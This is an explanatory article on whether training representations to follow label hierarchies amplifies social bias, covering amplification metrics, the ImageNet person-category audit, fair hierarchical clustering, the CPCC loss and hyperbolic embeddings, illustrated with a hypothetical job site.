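# Bias amplification in representations trained on hierarchical categories, and fairness constraints to limit it

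## What it means for a hierarchical representation to amplify bias

Bias amplification is the tendency of a trained model to link a protected attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, to a category more strongly than its training data does. Many models treat their categories as an unordered list. Others use a hierarchy, in which narrow categories sit under broader ones, and are trained to organize their representations the same way. Taxonomies of objects, occupations and products are hierarchies of this kind, and the people who create them and collect the data introduce social biases. A model can have these biases without the hierarchy making them worse, and few experiments have tested whether the hierarchy has that effect.

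### A job site as an example

Suppose a job site files each job seeker's profile under an occupation and each occupation under a broader field, such as engine designer under engineering and sculptor under the arts. This arrangement is a label tree, or hierarchy, in which each specific class belongs to a broader parent class and the parents meet at a root. A widely used example is ESCO, the European classification of skills, competences and occupations. *Unified Work Embeddings* (De Lange, Decorte and Van Hautte, 2025) uses a version of ESCO that links 3,039 job titles to 13,939 skills. The paper reports 124 titles under engineering professionals and 56 under creative and performing artists.

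The site's model compares a profile with an occupation by turning each into an embedding, also called a representation, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that works like a set of coordinates. Things the model treats as similar get coordinates close together, and an employer who searches for an engine designer sees the nearest profiles. A flat model learns its coordinates without using the tree. Structured representation learning also trains the model to make distances between embeddings follow distances in the tree. An engine designer is two steps from a food production engineer, through their shared parent, and four steps from a sculptor, through the root, so the engine designer's embedding should end up further from the sculptor's.

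A protected attribute is a characteristic on which unequal treatment is a concern. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) lists race, colour, religion, gender, disability and family status. Deleting the attribute from the profiles does not solve the problem, because other features predict it. Sometimes the job title alone is enough to predict it. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) includes a search for "lawyer" in Spanish, once as "abogado" and once as "abogada", over the same list of titles. The two rankings differ, although only the grammatical gender of the query has changed.

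The last term, base rate, means how common something is before anyone makes a prediction. Suppose the site holds the profiles of 200 men and 200 women, and 80 of the men and 20 of the women are engineers. The base rate of engineers is 40% among the men and 10% among the women, a gap of 30 percentage points in the data.

Ignoring base rates can reverse a finding. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined a set of photographs in which an earlier metric had associated ovens with men because 56% of the oven pictures showed a man. But men appeared in about 71% of all the pictures, so a picture with an oven was less likely than average to show a man.

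### Three claims and the comparison each one needs

Saying that a hierarchical model "amplifies bias" may mean that it reproduces the bias in its data, shows more bias than its data, or shows more bias than a flat model would. People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

To show that a model reproduces bias, we have to measure the bias in both its output and its training data and find that the two roughly agree. The Spanish lawyer rankings show unequal treatment, but without examining the training text we can't tell whether the model copied, enlarged or shrank the inequality. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) came closer to showing reproduction, using a classifier that predicts occupations from online biographies. The gender gap in how often the classifier recognised a person's true occupation was correlated with the existing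 gender imbalance in that occupation. The paper adds that such errors may compound the imbalance, which would go beyond reproduction.

A model amplifies bias when, by the same two measurements, the disparity in its output exceeds the disparity in its data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English-language learners, has the simplest definition. It subtracts the disparity in the data from the disparity in the predictions and counts a positive result as amplification. An experiment in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) found both reproduction and amplification. The training set for an image generator held 90% of one class and 10% of another. A small base model generated the two classes in almost those proportions, while deeper models tended to overproduce the majority.

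Subtracting the bias in the training data from the bias in the output can overstate amplification if the training texts and the test inputs differ in how often they mention gender. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the gender balance of 62 occupations in the training images of the image generator Stable Diffusion with the balance in the images it produced. At first the model seemed to amplify bias by 12.57 percentage points on average. But their prompts never mentioned gender, while more than half of the training captions did, particularly when the person's gender was unusual for the job. For example, captions gave the gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics and 30% of the images of male mechanics. When they kept only captions that left gender out and resembled the prompts, the figure fell to 4.35 points.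 When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68. Some amplification remained, but most of the original figure came from differences between the captions and the prompts. An auditor of the job site could overstate amplification in the same way if the training profiles are full of first names and pronouns and the test profiles have none.

Measured amplification also depends on which data serve as the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky took one language model's guesses about which pronoun goes with which occupation and scored the same guesses against several baselines. They measured amplification of 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and −0.125 against US labour statistics, which would count as a reduction. Only a comparison with the training data measures amplification as defined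 here. A comparison with labour statistics measures how the data and the model together differ from the world.

Measuring the bias added by the hierarchy requires a different experiment, which trains two models on the same data with the same architecture and settings, one with the tree and one without (the flat model), and compares their biases. A hierarchy can reduce bias even when the model trained with it amplifies the bias in the data. Suppose the hierarchical model on the job site files 45% of the men and 5% of the women under engineering. Its gap is 40 points and the data's is 30, so it amplifies bias by 10 points. If the flat model's gap is 33 points, the hierarchy added 7 points. If the flat model's gap is 44 points, the hierarchy reduced the gap by 4 points, although the hierarchical model still amplifies bias.

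Published measurements of bias do not always isolate the effect of the hierarchy. De Lange and colleagues measured how much closer male sentences were than female sentences to ESCO's engineering titles, relative to its arts titles. The effect size rose from 1.160 in the general-purpose model they started from to 1.570 after training on job data, while the effect size on a general test of career and family words barely changed, from 0.388 to 0.392. The increase is worrying for a job site, but the comparison is between a model before and after work-domain training, which introduced vacancy texts, synthetic data and a new training objective, not between a hierarchical model and a flat one. Without a measurement of the same association in the training data, the result does not establish amplification either.

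The term "structured" causes similar confusion. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), the study behind much of the later work on amplification, reported that "structured models" amplify the gender bias of their training data. "Structured" there means that the model predicts several linked labels jointly, such as an activity and the gender of the person doing it, not that the labels form a tree.

### Where the concern about hierarchies comes from

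Sinha, Yamada and colleagues (2024) proposed a way of training image models to follow a label tree in *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings*. They give the clearest statement of the concern in one sentence of their broader impact statement, in an appendix. They write that real-world hierarchical data often contains "existing biases which may be amplified by structured representation learning", and that it is therefore important to build in fairness constraints, meaning limits on how differently a model may treat groups.

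The sentence names the training method as the possible cause. Testing this would require comparing bias in models trained with and without the tree. The paper compares such models, but on other measures. Sinha and colleagues trained the same network both ways, three times each, on CIFAR100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes. With the tree, accuracy on the specific classes rose from 74.96% to 76.68%. They also measured how faithfully the embeddings reproduced the tree and how well the model detected pictures from outside its classes. They did not measure bias between groups of people or test a fairness constraint. Higher average accuracy does not rule out greater bias, since an average can rise while results for a small group get worse.

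Later papers give similar warnings. *Polaris* (2026), which presents another method for hierarchical concepts, warns in its impact statement that better hierarchical modelling could amplify biases where the underlying data or taxonomy is incomplete or skewed. When a model builds its own tree, bias can also enter through the tree. *Deep Taxonomic Networks for Unsupervised Hierarchical Prototype Discovery* (2025) warns that a learned taxonomy could entrench societal biases, and *Uncovering Semantic Hierarchies in Text-Attributed Graphs via Variational EM-based LLM-GNN Synergy* (2026) warns that an induced hierarchy "may inherit or amplify existing biases". *RAP* (2026), which is about compressing hierarchical embeddings, mentions in its ethics statement only that biases may persist, which is reproduction rather than amplification, and adds that its evaluations do not establish fairness.

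These five passages agree with one another and are reasonable, but they are conjectures rather than results. Amplification in general is better supported. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) describes the empirical evidence as growing and the theory as poorly understood.

### Disparity without amplification

A model can pass a test for amplification and still treat groups very differently. We can see this with two common definitions of fairness, both of which can be checked using only counts.

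Demographic parity requires that each group receive a given prediction at the same rate. If Ŷ = 1 means that the model files a profile under engineering, and A is the person's gender, then

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman).

Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, brings in the truth. With Y = 1 for a person who really is an engineer, it requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

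For y = 1, this means equal true-positive rates, so the model correctly labels the same share of engineers in each group. For y = 0, it means equal false-positive rates, so the model mislabels the same share of non-engineers in each group.

Here are four models the job site might end up with. Each receives the same data, in which 80 of 200 men and 20 of 200 women are engineers.

| Model | Men filed under engineering | Women filed under engineering | Gap in filing rates | True-positive rate (men, women) | False-positive rate (men, women) |
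|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80 (all correct) | 20 (all correct) | 30 points | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Right totals, uneven errors | 80 (72 correct) | 20 (12 correct) | 30 points | 90%, 60% | 6.7%, 4.4% |
| Equal filing | 50 (all correct) | 50 (20 correct) | 0 points | 62.5%, 100% | 0%, 16.7% |
| Amplifying | 90 (80 correct) | 10 (all correct) | 40 points | 100%, 50% | 8.3%, 0% |

The perfect model has zero amplification because its 30-point gap matches the gap in the data. Like any perfect model, it satisfies equalized odds. But it fails demographic parity badly, since an employer browsing the engineering section sees four men for every woman. Whether it is acceptable to reproduce an existing inequality depends on what the site is for. Seshadri and colleagues note that even preserving a bias may be undesirable.

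The model with uneven errors is more troubling. Its totals are right, so its amplification is also zero, but it misses 40% of the women who are engineers and only 10% of the men who are. Wang and Russakovsky found a similar pattern in real predictions from COMPAS, a criminal risk score used in the United States. When they compared two racial groups, amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold for calling someone high risk. But at every realistic threshold, one group had a much higher false-positive rate, meaning that a larger share of its members who did not go on to reoffend were wrongly labelled high risk. Wang and Russakovsky conclude that a lack of amplification should not count as proof of fairness here. Labels for criminal risk typically come from arrest records, which are themselves biased, so matching them is a doubtful goal to begin with.

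Both fairness definitions have problems. The equal-filing model achieves demographic parity by hiding 30 male engineers and misfiling 30 women who are not engineers, which helps nobody. Hardt and colleagues object more generally that parity permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in another, and that it rules out the perfect model whenever base rates differ. Equalized odds avoids both problems by treating the recorded labels as correct. But if the site's staff have been labelling women who do engineering work as technical assistants, a model that repeats those labels without error still satisfies equalized odds.

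### Classes and groups of people

The hierarchy so far has been one of classes. The classes are occupations, and gender is an attribute of the people the site files under them. Groups of people can also form a hierarchy, such as women, women over fifty, and women over fifty from a particular ethnic minority. A site can use an elaborate tree of occupations and check only two genders, or use a flat list of occupations and check dozens of nested groups.

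A fair result for a broad group does not guarantee fair results for the groups inside it. Suppose that 15 of the 20 female engineers in the example with uneven errors are under fifty and 5 are older, and that the model recognises 12 of the younger women and none of the older ones. The true-positive rate is then 60% for women overall, but 80% for the younger women and zero for the older ones, a difference that inspecting the occupation tree would not reveal.

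A single tree can combine both kinds of hierarchy. CIFAR100 has a parent class called "people", with baby, boy, girl, man and woman beneath it, so the classes are groups defined by age and gender. Demographic parity makes no sense for a class like "woman", since a correct model should apply that label to women and not to men. The tree also puts all five classes at the same distance from one another, so a model that follows the tree exactly must place every pair equally far apart, even though a boy and a girl differ only in gender, a girl and a woman only in age, and a boy and a woman in both.

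## Checking the hierarchy before training

CIFAR100 has only five classes of people, so a developer can check them quickly. Many hierarchies are far larger, and developers often use ones that others built. Bias can enter through the category names, the examples in each category, or the way the tree groups the categories. Before training, a developer should find out which categories describe people, which of those are offensive or impossible to see in an image, who appears in each one, and which parent each one has.

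In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) carried out most of this check on ImageNet, a collection of about 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 categories. ImageNet's creators took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and places each set under a broader one. They collected pictures for each category from search engines and paid online workers to confirm that the pictures matched. Other inherited hierarchies come from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts with their own biases.

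### Offensive categories and categories that cannot be seen

The audit covered all 2,832 categories under "person", which held about 8.3% of the images. Most research uses a smaller set of 1,000 ImageNet categories, and only three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But people also appear in pictures of other things, so counting the person categories doesn't find every image of a person. Luccioni and Crawford (2024) report in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* that 17% of the images in the smaller set contain at least one face.

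In 2009 ImageNet's creators removed categories that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but many other offensive categories remained. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen describe a photograph of a young man drinking beer under the label "alcoholic, alky, dipsomaniac, boozer, lush, soaker, souse".

Yang and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to mark each category as offensive in any context, sensitive (likely to offend if someone applies it wrongly) or safe. The instructions told them to reject a category if they could think of any reason against including it. The students flagged 1,593 categories, 438 as offensive and 1,155 as sensitive, according to The Art Newspaper (2019). Most of the rejections therefore depended on how someone might use a word, and a different panel could have rejected different categories. The labels were also not entirely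 consistent, since the instructions list "woman" as an example of a sensitive category, yet "daughter" and "sister" were marked safe.

That left 1,239 categories, many of which, such as "philanthropist", can't be identified from a photograph. Search engines return pictures for such words anyway, and they tend to return the most distinctive ones. Yang and colleagues found that the pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions, so a model trained on those pictures would learn to identify Bahamians by the costume.

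To find these categories, the researchers measured imageability, a psychology term for how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Online workers rated each category from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and the researchers averaged about nine ratings per category. They excluded workers who did badly on 20 test words with obvious answers, such as "skier" and "agnostic". They recommended keeping only categories that scored at least 4. "Rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20) passed, while "bookworm" (3.77) and "job candidate" (2.64) did not. Only 158 of the original 2,832 categories (5.6%) passed both this test and the earlier one. Yang and colleagues say "at most" 158 should remain, because a category that passes both tests can still be unsuitable.

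The imageability score is an imperfect measure of whether a photograph can show that a person belongs to a category. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Workers also gave low scores to words they did not know. "Cotter", which means a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

Classifier accuracy is a weak guide to which categories to drop. Yang and colleagues trained a standard network on 143 of the safe categories, with 1,000 images each. Accuracy was 63.8% on the categories that were easy to picture and 53.0% on the rest, but the correlation between imageability and accuracy was weak (0.23). The network recognised "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, 89% of the time, so a developer who relied on accuracy would have kept that category. But its pictures were heavily skewed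 towards ancient artefacts, and some contained no people.

### Who appears in each category

The researchers next sampled 100 images from each of the 139 remaining categories that had at least that many, and asked online workers to record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people who seemed to belong to the category.

Women were under-represented overall, although some categories were mostly female. On average, only 6.2% of a category's images showed someone with dark skin, and the categories with high shares tended to follow stereotypes, such as "rapper" (66.4%) and "basketball player" (34.5%). "First lady" reached 51.9% because most of its pictures were of Michelle Obama. Age was also uneven, and only 81 of the 139 categories had enough pictures of all three adult age groups (18 to 40, 40 to 65, and over 65) for the researchers to offer a balanced version, compared with 131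 for gender and 117 for skin colour.

Any later measurement of amplification needs these shares as a baseline. But Yang and colleagues did not publish the labels for individual images, because a wrong label could distress the person in the photograph. They acknowledge that outsiders therefore can't use the labels to compare a model's error rates between groups. Outsiders can't use them to measure amplification either. A company auditing its own data can avoid this problem by keeping the labels private and using them only for testing.

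Instead of releasing the labels, the researchers proposed a web tool that would rebalance a category by removing images of the over-represented group. Suppose a category has 400 images of men and 100 of women, and a user asks for equal numbers. The tool first discards 10% of the women's images, so that nobody can work out the gender of the people in the removed images simply by comparing the two versions. It then cuts the men's images to match, leaving 90 of each and removing 320 of the original 500 images. Balancing gender and skin colour together would leave even fewer, so the tool would handle one attribute at a time.

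Rebalancing also changes only how many people of each group appear, not how the images show them. Most images in the "mother" category are of women holding children, and removing images at random would not change that.

### Which parent each category has

The audit did not check where each category sits in the tree. The students who judged offensiveness saw a category's identification number, its name and its definition, but not its parent. The parent makes no difference to a flat model, but structured representation learning uses it to set distances, so a badly placed category can do harm even if its name is inoffensive and its examples are balanced.

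Suppose the job site files childminders under domestic services, next to cleaners, and nursery teachers under education. In the tree, a childminder is two steps from a cleaner and four steps from a nursery teacher. Training then pushes childminders' profiles away from nursery teachers' profiles, and an employer looking for nursery staff is less likely to see them. If most childminders are women, this mostly harms women. To catch this, reviewers need to see each category together with its parent and its siblings. They can also compare occupations that need similar skills but employ mostly men or mostly women, and check whether they are placed similarly in the tree.

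Reviewers should also look for duplicate and overlapping categories. ImageNet had two categories called "bridegroom", one for a man who has recently married and another for a man taking part in his own wedding. The classifier recognised the first only 40% of the time, mainly because it confused the two. Among the 158 surviving categories, Luccioni and Crawford found overlaps such as "professor" and "assistant professor". They also found labels, such as "friend" and "stranger", that depend on who is looking.

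Deleting a category that has children can create a new problem. The developer must either delete the children too or attach them to another parent, and moving them changes their distance from other categories.

### What has happened to ImageNet since

The team had already disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, during the audit. In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced a new version without 2,702 of the person categories. Luccioni and Crawford's figures give 2,674, which is also 2,832 minus 158. The new version has 13,153,500 images, about a million fewer than before. The rebalancing tool seems never to have been released, and Yang and colleagues' project page still did not list one in August 2026.

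The removal was incomplete because some photographs were in more than one ImageNet category. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 images from the old version that remained under another label. Some of the changes were harmless, such as "songstress" becoming "singer". But some pictures from "cover girl" were now under "G-string", and some from "lover" were under "bosom". These photographs of people were now in categories for objects and body parts, where an audit of the person branch would miss them.

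In a 2024 survey, Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models from one widely used public library, all trained on the large version of ImageNet. Only one was trained on the 2021 release, although 20 of the models were newer than it. Another 24 were trained on the 2011 version, 38 on unofficial copies made inside companies, and two on a reduced version. These proportions may have changed since, and other libraries may differ. Anyone who starts from a ready-made model should find out which version its makers used, since its representation may have been learned from categories that ImageNet has since withdrawn.

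Luccioni and Crawford also criticise the two tests themselves. They point out that the audit never defines "safe" or specifies for whom a category is supposed to be safe. The "sleeper" category passed, although it includes people photographed asleep on trains without their knowledge. Their main objection is that a photograph can't establish who someone is. For example, a woman holding a child may not be a mother. If they are right, better filtering would not be enough, and dataset creators should stop assigning such categories to people from pictures. Yang and colleagues raise a milder version of this concern when they ask whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball". The objection is weaker for a job site, where people state their own occupations.

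### Hierarchies learned by clustering

Some developers have no existing hierarchy and let an algorithm build one. Hierarchical clustering usually starts with every data point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one is left. The record of merges is a tree, with individual points as its leaves. The clusters have no category names to inspect, but they can still divide people by gender or ethnicity.

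*Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* (Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to prevent this in non-hierarchical clustering. Each point has a colour that stands for its protected group, and every cluster must contain the colours in roughly equal numbers. *Fair Hierarchical Clustering* (Ahmadian, Epasto and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to trees by requiring that no colour make up more than a fixed share α of any cluster. Leaves are exempt because a single point has only one colour.

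A tree can contain thousands of clusters, but only the lowest ones above the leaves need checking. If two separate clusters obey the limit, so does their union. Let r(A) be the number of red points in cluster A and |A| its size. If r(A) ≤ α|A| and r(B) ≤ α|B|, then

r(A ∪ B) = r(A) + r(B) ≤ α|A| + α|B| = α|A ∪ B|.

For example, with a limit of 60% women, a cluster with 3 women among 5 people and another with 5 women among 10 people both meet the limit. Together they have 8 women among 15 people, or 53%. Every higher cluster is a union of lower ones, so the limit holds all the way to the root. The same argument works for a minimum share.

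Ahmadian and colleagues therefore build a fair tree by first dividing the points into fairlets, which are fair groups that can't be split into two smaller fair groups. They then run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the fairlets.

Suppose the job site clusters eight people by years of experience. The four women have 0, 1, 10 and 11 years, and the four men have 3, 4, 13 and 14. If neither gender may make up more than half of a cluster, each fairlet is one woman and one man. In the table, W0 is the woman with no experience, M3 is the man with three years, and so on.

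| Level | Ordinary tree | Fair tree |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | W0 and W1; M3 and M4; W10 and W11; M13 and M14 | W0 and M3; W1 and M4; W10 and M13; W11 and M14 |
| Groups of four | W0, W1, M3, M4; W10, W11, M13, M14 | The same |
| Root | All eight | The same |

In the ordinary tree, both people in every pair are the same gender. The fair tree changes only the pairs, but the people in each pair are three years apart instead of one.

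Researchers often measure this kind of loss with a quantity called cost. For each pair of points, they multiply the similarity by the size of the smallest cluster containing both, then add up the results. A good tree has a low cost because it groups similar points in small clusters. If similarity is 1/(1 + distance), the ordinary tree in the example has a cost of 24.4 and the fair tree has a cost of 26.4, an increase of 8%.

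### How much fairness costs

Ahmadian and colleagues tested their method on census and bank records, using gender, race, marital status and age as the colours. The ordinary algorithm always produced single-colour clusters at some level. Fair trees built from random fairlets kept about 84% to 94% of the ordinary tree's score on a related measure called value, which is higher when distant points stay apart until near the root. The researchers raised this to at least 99% by swapping points of the same colour between fairlets to bring each fairlet's members closer together.

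Cost is harder to control than value. Researchers judge an algorithm by the worst-case ratio of its tree's cost to the lowest possible cost. For n points, Ahmadian and colleagues guaranteed only a ratio that grows roughly as n^(5/6), and only for two colours in equal numbers. An algorithm from 2022, published in *Generalized Reductions* (Knittel, Springer and colleagues, 2023), reduced this to n^δ times some logarithmic factors, where δ can be any small positive constant. It also handles several colours in unequal numbers. *Fair, Polylog-Approximate Low-Cost Hierarchical Clustering* (Knittel, Springer and colleagues, 2023) then reduced the ratio to the order of log² n. The best guarantee without a fairness limit grows only as the square root of log n. For a million points, leaving out constants and smaller factors, n^(5/6) is 100,000, log² n is about 400, and the square root of log n is between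 4 and 5.

Both newer algorithms start from an ordinary tree and repair it. The second one splits the root into several clusters of similar size, ranks them by their share of one colour, and merges clusters from different parts of the ranking. Suppose four equal clusters are 90%, 70%, 40% and 0% red. The algorithm merges the first with the third and the second with the fourth, giving clusters that are 65% and 35% red. It then does the same for any other colours and repeats the process inside each new cluster. The resulting proportions are only approximately right, and the errors can build up further down the tree.

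In experiments on census data with one member of the smaller racial group for every seven of the larger, both algorithms moved the clusters' proportions towards 1 to 7. Knittel and colleagues also measured clustering cost on samples of 128 to 2,048 people. The fair trees had a higher cost than the ordinary ones, and the gap widened with sample size, but their cost stayed within a small multiple of the ordinary trees' cost. This is much better than the worst-case guarantee, although 2,048 people is a small sample for a real job site.

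### Whether balanced clusters hide real differences

Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues (2024) object in *Fair Clustering* that a balance rule can hide the structure people often use clustering to find. In the example above, the ordinary tree clearly shows that the women at each career stage have less experience than the men, but the fair tree obscures this difference by pairing them up. Balance can also make everyone worse off. If a city forms school districts by clustering and the groups live far apart, balanced schools may mean long journeys for children of both groups.

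The 99% result does not resolve this objection. Dickerson and colleagues point out that a measure like cost or value is only a stand-in for finding the real structure, so a tree can score well and still be misleading.

The best argument for balancing clusters across groups is that clusters often determine what people receive. *Fair Algorithms for Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering* (Chhabra, Vashishth and Mohapatra, 2020) describes a hypothetical bank that clusters households by education, income and similar features, then offers loans to the most promising clusters. Because past inequality affects education and income, those clusters will contain mostly white households and men. The difference between the groups is real, but acting on it denies other groups a chance to catch up. A balance rule guarantees each group some share of the offers.

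Both sides rely on invented examples rather than measured outcomes, and they mostly discuss different uses. A researcher who wants to know how experience differs by gender should not impose balance. A company that sends job adverts to whole clusters has good reason to consider balancing them, if it also checks how far people have been moved from others like them. Knittel and colleagues likewise advise deciding case by case, partly because treating groups proportionally can conflict with treating similar individuals alike.

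### Why the guarantee does not cover a tree of classes

Fair clustering limits the makeup of each cluster in a tree whose leaves are individual people. In the job site's occupation tree, the leaves are classes, and a trained model assigns people to them. The union property still holds for the training data, so if men make up at most 60% of the examples in every occupation, they make up at most 60% in every field. But this property doesn't prevent the trained model from assigning men and women to classes at different rates or making more mistakes about one group.

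Running a fair clustering algorithm on the occupations themselves would not help either. Each occupation would need a colour, perhaps marking whether it employs mostly men or mostly women, and every parent would need a mixture of the two. The algorithm might group engine designers with midwives to achieve that mixture. Distances in the tree would no longer reflect how similar two jobs are, so training a model to follow them would defeat the purpose of using a hierarchy.

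## How training builds a hierarchy into a representation

A label tree changes a model's embeddings only if training enforces it. Structured representation learning does this by adding a term to the loss, the number that training minimizes. Zeng, Tachet des Combes and Zhao (2023) introduced the method in *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy*, and Sinha and colleagues later moved it into hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits trees better.

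### The loss and the CPCC

The final layer of a neural network turns each embedding into a probability for each class. An ordinary classification loss, such as cross-entropy, is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability, but it does not depend on which classes are related. If the model gives an engine designer's true occupation a probability of 20%, the loss is the same whether the remaining 80% goes to food production engineer or to sculptor.

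The structured method subtracts a second term:

loss = classification loss − α × CPCC

The cophenetic correlation coefficient (CPCC) is the correlation between distances in the tree and distances in the representation. It ranges from −1 to 1, and at 1 the two sets of distances, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. The formula subtracts the CPCC, so a higher CPCC lowers the loss. The weight α sets how much the tree matters, and α = 0 gives the flat model.

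To calculate the CPCC, we need two distances for every pair of classes u and v. The tree distance t(u, v) is the number of steps on the shortest path between them. For the feature distance ρ(u, v), we average the embeddings of all the examples in each class, which gives the class's centroid, and measure the straight line between the two centroids. Then

CPCC = Σ (t − t̄)(ρ − ρ̄) / √[Σ (t − t̄)² × Σ (ρ − ρ̄)²],

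where the sums run over all pairs and t̄ and ρ̄ are the average distances.

Suppose the job site's tree puts nurses and carers under one parent and physicians under another. A model trained without the tree places nurses closest to physicians, perhaps because both groups' profiles mention hospitals and medication.

| Pair | Tree distance | Feature distance before | Feature distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
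| Nurse and carer | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Nurse and physician | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Carer and physician | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| CPCC | | 0 | 1 |

The tree distances differ from their average by −4/3, 2/3 and 2/3. The first set of feature distances differs from its average by 0, −1 and 1. The products of these paired differences add up to 0 − 2/3 + 2/3 = 0, so the CPCC is 0. The second set differs from its average by −2, 1 and 1. Its products with the tree differences add up to 8/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 4, and the denominator is √(8/3 × 6) = 4, so the CPCC is 1. If α is 1, raising the CPCC from 0 to 1 takes 1 off the loss, so moving from the first set to the second lowers the total loss as long as the classification loss rises by less than 1.

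Training on the tree has moved nurse away from physician, although their features were close. Other distances, such as 3, 4 and 4, would also score 1, because rescaling all the distances or adding a constant to each doesn't change the correlation. But any distances that score 1 put nurses nearer to carers than to physicians, which reverses the original order. As with the childminders in the job site's tree, this can hide women from employers if most of the nurses are women. It does no harm when an employer needs a licensed physician, but it may when a nurse or a physician could do the job.

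Training uses small batches, so each centroid averages only the class members in the current batch. With 100 classes and a batch of 128, a class often has only one example in the batch. If every example in a batch has the same parent, all the tree distances are equal and the CPCC formula would divide by zero, so Zeng, Tachet des Combes and Zhao set the CPCC to zero for that batch.

### Training also follows a bad tree

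The formula applies to any tree, whether or not the tree makes sense. Zeng, Tachet des Combes and Zhao trained a model on pictures of handwritten digits with a tree that separated odd numbers from even ones, a distinction unrelated to how the digits look. The CPCC rose from 0.108 without the tree term to 0.9996 with it, and accuracy on the individual digits went from 99.05% to 99.28%.

In *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy with Fast Optimal Transport*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) altered the class hierarchy of CIFAR100. They merged parent classes that were next to each other alphabetically, such as flowers and food containers, under a new parent, and the embeddings of the merged classes moved closer together. With the same method, accuracy on the specific classes stayed between 71.9% and 72.6% whether they used the standard tree or either of two altered ones.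 A developer who mistakenly groups childminders with cleaners therefore can't count on a fall in accuracy to reveal the mistake.

The tree also affects classes added later. Zeng, Tachet des Combes and Zhao showed their CIFAR100 models one labelled picture of each of 40 new classes. Adding the tree lowered accuracy on these classes from 28.1% to 25.7%, and accuracy fell with all seven classification losses they tried. They explain that grouping classes under a parent leaves the parent's new children close together and hard to separate. The tree made the models better at naming a new class's parent (from 42.9% to 44.6%), and on two other datasets it slightly raised accuracy on the new classes.

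### Why a tree does not fit in ordinary space

A model can't always reproduce a tree's distances, even when the tree is sensible. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with five classes. A and B sit under a parent F, and C, D and E sit under a parent G. Each child is one step from its parent, so C and D are two steps apart. If C and D are 2 apart in ordinary (Euclidean) space with any number of dimensions, the only point at distance 1 from both is their midpoint, so G must be there. By the same reasoning, G is the midpoint of D and E. But then C and E are the same point, although they are different classes.

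Sinha and colleagues make the same claim for the five classes without their parents, but their argument works only in three dimensions. They place A and B on the line through the centre of triangle CDE at right angles to it. In four dimensions, we can put A and B one unit either side of a point about 3.7 units from the triangle's centre, and every distance is correct. More generally, *Roundness properties of ultrametric spaces* (2012) includes a theorem showing that if all of a tree's leaves are equally deep, n + 1 leaves fit exactly in n dimensions and never in fewer. CIFAR100's 100 classes therefore need 99 dimensions, and the embeddings in Sinha and colleagues' experiments had 512. The 3,039 job titles in ESCO would need 3,038 if they were all equally deep, far more than most embeddings have.

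So the difficulty comes from the parents and from large trees. A perfect CPCC requires less than an exact fit, because the feature distances only need to lie on a straight line when plotted against the tree distances, but including the parents makes that impossible too. A parent's centroid is the average of its members. In the five-class tree, F would have to be halfway between A and B, at 0.5 times the distance between them. G would have to be at the centre of an equilateral triangle formed by its children, at 0.58 times the distance between them, but the tree distances require these two fractions to be equal.

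### Moving the tree into hyperbolic space

In hyperbolic space, the available space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches does in a tree. A circle of radius 5 has a circumference of about 31 in flat space and about 466 in hyperbolic space of standard curvature. If C, D and E are each 10 apart in a tree, G would be exactly 5 from each of them. The centre of a triangle with the same side lengths is 5.77 from each corner in flat space and 5.14 in hyperbolic space, which is much closer to the tree distance.

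Sinha and colleagues' method, HypStructure, uses the Poincaré ball, which represents all of hyperbolic space inside an ordinary ball by shrinking everything near the edge. The ball has radius 1/√c, where c is the strength of the curvature. They used c = 1.

The method starts by moving each embedding v into the ball, keeping its direction and changing its length:

z = tanh(√c‖v‖) × v / (√c‖v‖).

Embeddings of length 1, 2 and 3 land 0.76, 0.96 and 0.995 from the centre, and none reaches the edge.

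Next, the method finds a centroid for every class, every parent and the root. A plain average of the coordinates would ignore the curvature of the space, so the method converts the points to the Klein model, which represents the same space with its shortest paths as straight lines. It takes a weighted average there and converts the result back. Each point's weight is 1/√(1 − c‖z‖²), so examples near the edge have more influence on the average. With c = 1, the weight is 1 at the centre, 1.25 at a distance of 0.6 and about 7 at 0.99.

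The distance between two centroids x and y is

d(x, y) = (1/√c) arcosh[1 + 2c‖x − y‖² / ((1 − c‖x‖²)(1 − c‖y‖²))].

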